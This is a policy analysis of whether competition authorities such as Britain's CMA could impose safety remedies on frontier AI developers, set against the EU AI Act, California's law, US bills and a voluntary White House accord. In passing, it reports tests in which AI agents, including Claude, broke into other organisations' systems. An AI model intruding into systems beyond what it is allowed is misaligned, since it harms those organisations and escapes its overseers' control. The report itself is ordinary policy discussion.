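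In *AF* (2009), the government had placed suspected terrorists under strict controls, partly on secret evidence. The House of Lords held that they must be told enough of the case against them to give their lawyers effective instructions, even if some of the detail stays secret. That case concerned people's liberty, so a company might receive less protection. But a developer should at least see all the results for its own model, because it already has the model and can repeat the tests.

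Evidence about rivals is more difficult. The authority needs several companies' schedules to show that developers cut their testing when a competitor is about to launch. An economist in a confidentiality ring can check whether the dates match, but only a specialist can judge whether three weeks of automated tests were as good as eight weeks of manual ones. Many of these specialists work for the developers. The government's testers could help, but not if they had also supplied the evidence against the developer.

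An authority can do harm by wrongly delaying a model or by wrongly allowing a developer to publish its weights, so it should look first at which mistake it can undo. A developer can still release a model after a mistaken eight-week delay, but nobody can recall every copy of the weights once they are published.

The public could also compensate developers for mistaken delays. For example, a developer with sales of £4 billion a year and a new model that would raise them by a fifth would lose about £123 million in sales from an eight-week delay, and less than that in profit. The public could afford that if the authority made few mistakes, and having to pay compensation would discourage the authority from acting on weak evidence.

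A lower standard of proof may be justified for short delays. The authority could order a delay on reasonable grounds for suspicion, which is already enough to open a British market investigation, but would have to prove the facts before extending it. American law has long allowed authorities to act before a hearing in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed a city to seize and destroy poultry it considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. Delaying a model is less drastic, since the model still exists when the hearing begins.

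### What the safeguards would cost in time

Each objection has a practical answer, though some answers are slow. The times below are rough estimates for an order on frontier AI:

| Objection | Safeguard | Extra time before the order takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| No rule to follow in advance | published criteria and likely remedies | none, if published before the case opens |
| A bystander bears the remedy | proof that nobody else can do the job, and payment of its costs | a few weeks |
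| An innocent owner loses property | independent valuation and a minimum price | two or three months, for forced sales only |
| The same body suspects and decides | a separate panel, with outside experts who advise but do not vote | almost none |
| The firm cannot see the evidence | a confidentiality ring, open from the provisional findings | one or two months |
| Courts do not ask whether the order was right | a fast merits appeal on the main facts | six months or more if the order has to wait, otherwise none |
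| The harm is only a forecast | a short order that lapses unless the authority proves its case | none |

The effect of an appeal on the order matters most. In Germany an appeal suspends an order under section 32f, whereas in Britain an order stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise. A developer can tolerate an eight-week waiting period while a court considers whether it was justified, especially if the developer will be compensated if it wins. Such an order could include every relevant safeguard in the table and take effect perhaps two months later than it would without them.

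A forced sale should wait for the appeal, because a court cannot easily reverse it. BAA kept Stansted through nearly four years of argument, and a buyer still wanted the airport at the end. A cloud company could spend just as long contesting the sale of its stake in an AI developer, but by then another developer might be making the most dangerous models.

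## Market investigations compared with direct regulation of AI

A law aimed at AI can require every developer to test its models without anyone first proving that a market is working badly. A market investigation therefore has most to offer where no such law exists. Britain is the obvious case, because the CMA already has the power to investigate and Parliament has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, confirmed in November that there was no such law. The legislative programme announced in May did not include an AI bill either, according to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

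### Speed

A British market study followed by an investigation can last up to three years. The single review the government has proposed would be limited to 24 months, extendable by six.

Developers move much faster. Google DeepMind gave selected users Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Neon was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, about five months later. If both companies kept up those rates, this many releases would fall within one investigation:

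| Timetable | Length | Google models | Versions of Claude Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law, with a study first | 36 months | about 90 | about 7 |
| Proposed review | 24 months | about 60 | about 5 |
| Proposed review with extension | 30 months | about 75 | about 6 |

The Google figures are probably too high because they extrapolate from seven busy weeks to the next two years. But even at Anthropic's pace, if the CMA began an investigation by gathering evidence about one model, customers would be using that model's fifth successor by the time the investigation ended.

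The release of new models during an investigation is a bigger problem for the CMA's evidence than for its order. The CMA can word an order to cover models that don't exist yet, but its findings would describe old ones, and a developer could argue that it had since fixed the problems the CMA found.

The cloud computing case suggests that delay is a real problem. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened its market study in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It referred the market to the CMA a year later, and the CMA published its final decision in July 2025, 33 months after the study opened. The main result was a recommendation that the CMA consider using its separate digital markets powers against Amazon and Microsoft.

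Milder remedies could come sooner under the proposed system. A duty to publish test results might take 18 months, which the CMA thinks is enough for simpler cases, while a new system of outside evaluation would probably need the full 24. Linklaters doubts, in *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*, that the CMA could deliver remedies as large as open banking in that time.

Interim orders would not help much. After its final report, the CMA can use section 158 of the Enterprise Act to stop "pre-emptive action", meaning steps that would make the final remedy harder to carry out. For example, if the CMA had decided that a cloud company must sell its stake in a developer, it could stop the company from merging the two businesses first. It could not use section 158 to hold back a dangerous model while it investigated. Germany's general power to take interim measures depends on a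 probable breach of competition law, so it does not appear to cover no-fault cases.

New laws are slow too. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Once in force, however, a safety law applies to each new model from the start, whereas a competition authority has to investigate before it can order anything. A CMA-style order might come sooner than legislation in a country with no AI law, but a market investigation would rarely save time where a law already exists.

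### How far an order reaches

Under section 86 of the Enterprise Act, which also applies to market investigations, a CMA order can cover what a company does abroad if the company carries on business in the UK. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes them as outside Britain's jurisdiction, which is too pessimistic for CMA orders.

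The Court of Appeal read this condition broadly in 2014. The Competition Commission had barred Akzo Nobel, a Dutch paint maker, from buying the Italian company Metlac. Akzo Nobel argued that only its subsidiaries did business in Britain. The court upheld the ban because the parent was involved closely enough in running the British business.

The CMA could, at least in law, order an American developer to run certain tests in San Francisco before selling a model in London. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide turnover for breaking such an order. A developer with sales of £20 billion could be fined up to £1 billion.

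A developer could avoid the order by leaving the British market or releasing its models there later. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece by Smith (2026), cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith blames regulatory friction, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so rules on AI safety cannot explain much of the British figure. The figure does suggest that developers are willing to delay or forgo releases in Britain.

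An open-weight model is even harder to control. If a Chinese laboratory with no British business publishes a model's weights, people in Britain can download them whatever the CMA decides.

German competition law applies to any restriction of competition that has effects in Germany, even if a company caused it elsewhere. The Bundeskartellamt could therefore issue an order to an American developer with German customers, subject to the limits of section 32f. A German testing duty would face another obstacle, because the AI Act is meant to give the whole EU one set of rules. A developer would argue that a member state cannot add its own safety requirements by calling them competition law.

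The EU has no general market investigation power, but the AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission can therefore reach American developers more directly than any national competition authority could.

The US would be the best place for an order on American developers, but it has no equivalent power. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can make companies answer detailed questions about their business without suspecting them of wrongdoing. This is something like a British market study with compulsory questions, and the FTC cannot order remedies on that basis. To change what a developer does, it would have to show a breach of the law or make a rule under some other power.

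### What competition authorities know about AI

The CMA has studied AI since May 2023, when it announced a review of foundation models, the large models on which other AI products are built. The review covered competition and consumer protection, and left safety, security, copyright and human rights to the government and other regulators. In its first report, in September 2023, the CMA proposed principles for the market, such as access to computing power and data, a choice of models, and clear information about their risks. In an April 2024 update, it found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies.

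The CMA then examined several of these partnerships under merger law:

| Partnership | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | outside merger control (2024) |
| Microsoft and Inflection | cleared after a first-stage review (2024) |
| Amazon and Anthropic | outside merger control (2024) |
| Google and Anthropic | outside merger control (2024) |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | outside merger control (2025) |

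The CMA learned a good deal from these cases about how developers depend on cloud companies, which would be useful in an investigation of racing between developers. But it was examining control and competition, not whether the models were safe. The Microsoft and OpenAI case took about 15 months and ended when the CMA decided it had no jurisdiction.

In 2026 the CMA addressed safety narrowly, as a duty that suppliers owe to their customers and not to outsiders. It published guidance on AI agents, and when Meta launched Muse in November, the CMA told suppliers to put "the safety, security and interests of their customers at the heart of design". It also warned that suppliers will always know more than customers about an agent's limits and risks, which is close to the argument that buyers cannot judge a model's safety.

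In the Muse case, the CMA also worked quickly without a market investigation. Meta told the CMA about its plans several weeks before the launch and changed its terms and conditions after discussions with the authority. An existing law was enough because Meta wanted to avoid trouble.

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used section 6(b) of the FTC Act to question five companies about investments in AI developers. In September 2025 it questioned seven companies about companion chatbots, including how the companies tested the chatbots for harm to children. So a competition authority can ask about safety testing, though the FTC is also a consumer protection agency and the children were users of the product.

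Britain's technical knowledge of AI sits mainly in the AI Security Institute. The minister for AI told Parliament in October that the institute has more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). But the institute is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the institute and a developer disagree about a risk.

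In Britain, the CMA therefore has the legal powers, while the institute has the expertise. During a market investigation, the CMA could demand a developer's testing schedules and internal messages, and ask the institute's staff to interpret them. But developers could become less open with the institute if they thought their voluntary disclosures might be used in a compulsory investigation. The two bodies would have to agree in advance which information the institute could pass on.

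### Flexibility and democratic mandate

A market investigation lets an authority fit a remedy to its findings and change the remedy later. The UK government wants to require the CMA to consider an expiry date for each new remedy and to review remedies at least once every ten years. The CMA already sets expiry dates by default. Ten years between reviews would be far too long for frontier AI, where an order might need reviewing every year.

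The government would also let sector regulators oversee the CMA's remedies, so the FCA, for example, could take over a banking order. Britain has no sector regulator for AI, so the CMA would have to supervise developers' testing itself for as long as the order lasted.

Safety laws can be flexible too. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change that threshold without new legislation, and can designate a model below it that is just as capable. Much of the detail about testing is in a code of practice, which is easier to revise than the law.

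Legislation has a clearly stronger democratic mandate than a market investigation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. The planned reform of the CMA goes some way towards this because, as Bird & Bird explains, the CMA's board answers to Parliament, unlike its independent panel members. But the board would only have to defend its decision to a committee afterwards, whereas legislation lets Parliament choose the acceptable level of risk beforehand.

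An agreement between a government and AI companies can have a weaker mandate than either a market investigation or direct regulation. Parliament at least passed the Enterprise Act, whereas the commitments that American developers made to the White House in September 2026 never went through Congress.

### The laws in force

The EU AI Act is the most developed direct alternative. A developer whose model poses a systemic risk must:

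- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them
- protect the model against theft and tampering

These duties protect people who are not customers, and no one has to prove that competition is weak or that the market caused the danger. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

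The fines also discourage racing, because a large enough penalty removes the advantage of skipping an evaluation. Developers can still race where the duties are vague. If the law requires an adequate evaluation but does not set a minimum of eight weeks, a developer in a hurry will look for the quickest evaluation that the Commission might accept.

Testing before release may be another gap in the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The Commission may disagree. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over these incidents as soon as that month.

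California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed those risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

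That law covers harm to outsiders, including mass deaths and damage of more than $1 billion. But it lets each developer write its own plan, sets no minimum testing standard and does not let the state stop a release. A developer that published an honest plan for three weeks of testing and followed it would probably comply. The penalty is also small for a company that might earn far more than $1 million by launching a day earlier.

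### The White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

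The accord is quick, and it gets several rivals to act at about the same time, which is what a careful developer would want. But each company chooses its own auditor, which is also a weakness of British company audits. Companies are also due to appoint their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may choose them before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. And because the commitments are voluntary, a developer that fell behind could abandon them.

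### What Congress might do

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The newsletter Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | What it leaves uncovered |
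|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | a new regulator without binding federal safety standards | developers would not know in advance how much testing was enough |
| MONITOR Act | approval before an advanced model's release | approval comes too late for accidents during testing |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | government evaluators inside companies, liability to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | most measures would start only after 18 months |

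The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering everything that a market investigation might be used for. Its liability rules would make developers pay for some of the harm to outsiders, and its limit on capability growth would slow all developers together. If Congress passed it in this form, there would be little reason to seek the same results through competition law. But it has only one Republican backer and is not yet a formal bill.

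Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would cover internal use, which a British order about the supply of goods and services might miss. It would not delay ordinary public releases, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

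Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". It is fair to be suspicious when a leading company designs the rules for its own industry. A market investigation has some advantage because the authority would also collect evidence from small developers and customers, and would have to consider whether its remedy protected the leading companies. But Congress can also hear from Anthropic's rivals, and an authority can give too much weight to the views of the companies that know most.

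### What Britain lacks

Ministers have begun to look for more direct powers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September they were considering how to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and require tests. Smith says the power would cover companies anywhere in the world, but that a developer would come within the bill as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company relied on its model. The bill might not cover the developer of a model that helped a criminal make a pathogen if no essential service used the model.

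The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The table sets out how far an order after a market investigation could fill each of them under present law:

| Gap | Could a CMA order fill it? |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | no, this is a political choice |
| No legal right of access to models | partly, since the CMA can demand documents during a case |
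| No independent check on safety claims | perhaps, where customers rely on the claims |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | hardly, because most of the powers concern supply |
| No safety evidence required before release | perhaps, for qualities that customers care about |
| No compulsory incident reports | perhaps, through a duty to give the CMA information |
| No power to stop a release | only on a bold reading of Schedule 8 |
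| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | very unlikely, since free models increase choice |
| Poor liability and redress | partly, if a developer breaks the order |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | no |

Each "perhaps" depends on the CMA first finding an adverse effect on competition. Redress may extend to people who were never customers. Under section 167 of the Enterprise Act, a firm owes its duty to obey an order to anyone who may be affected if it disobeys, and people who suffer loss can sue. If a developer broke an order to test its model against hijacking, and criminals then hijacked the model to attack a hospital, the patients might have a claim. They would still have to prove that the failure to test caused their loss.

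The committee recommends a simpler remedy, a set of measures that includes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty would protect the patients without requiring a finding about competition, and would cover more of the table than the CMA could.

A market investigation would still be useful for finding problems that safety inspectors, who test models, are unlikely to look for. By reading contracts, a competition authority might discover that a cloud company had promised a developer cheaper computing power if it launched a model by June, or that an evaluator would lose its largest client if it asked for more time. Parliament could let an AI regulator request the same documents, but the regulator would have to learn how to interpret and use them.

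### A study without orders

The CMA could look into the second of those problems now, with a market study of the companies and non-profit organisations that evaluate AI models. Consumers could be harmed by relying on models whose evaluators had too little time or independence. Since a market study would not force anyone to sell anything or delay a model, most of the due-process objections would not apply.

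The study could answer questions on which there is little public evidence:

- how much of each evaluator's income comes from its largest client
- how long developers give evaluators, and how much access
- whether contracts let developers stop evaluators from publishing bad results
- how often a developer replaces an evaluator after an unwelcome report
- how many evaluators are able to test for the most serious dangers

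Suppose the CMA found that one evaluator earned 70% of its income from a single developer, under a contract that the developer could end at a month's notice. The CMA would have good reason to recommend longer contracts, or having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, even without proof that the evaluator had been too lenient in its reports.

The answers may also show how much developers depend on a few suppliers. One outside partner built all the tests in which Claude broke into four organisations' systems. If several developers buy their tests from the same company, a mistake by that company can affect all of them.

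A CMA study would be well timed because the White House accord has given six companies a reason to hire auditors at once, and contracts signed in a hurry may set the pattern for years. A study opened in January 2027 would report by January 2028, but the CMA can publish findings earlier, as it did eight months into its private dentistry study. Cardell reported that private and public dentistry often share practices and staff. The AI Security Institute and private evaluators also need the same rare experts, so more private testing might leave the government with fewer people to check that testing.

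The government might also welcome such a study for economic reasons. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe and work as claimed. Foreign customers have more reason to pay for British evaluations if they trust the evaluators' independence.

The CMA can force companies to answer its questions during a study, which neither the institute nor a voluntary survey can do, but its recommendations are not binding. After studying road fuel, the CMA recommended in July 2023 that petrol stations share their prices so that drivers could find the cheapest, and the UK government made the regulations in December 2025. If recommendations about AI evaluators took as long, Anthropic could release about six more versions of Claude Fable between the CMA's report and the first new rule.

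Recommendations can also go unimplemented. In 2019 the CMA recommended making large companies use two audit firms jointly, but Parliament has not done so. Ministers would find recommendations about AI easier to adopt if they were already drafting an AI law. The CMA could then use a study to advise them on how to choose and pay evaluators, a question about incentives that it is well qualified to answer. Parliament would decide what the evaluators should look for.
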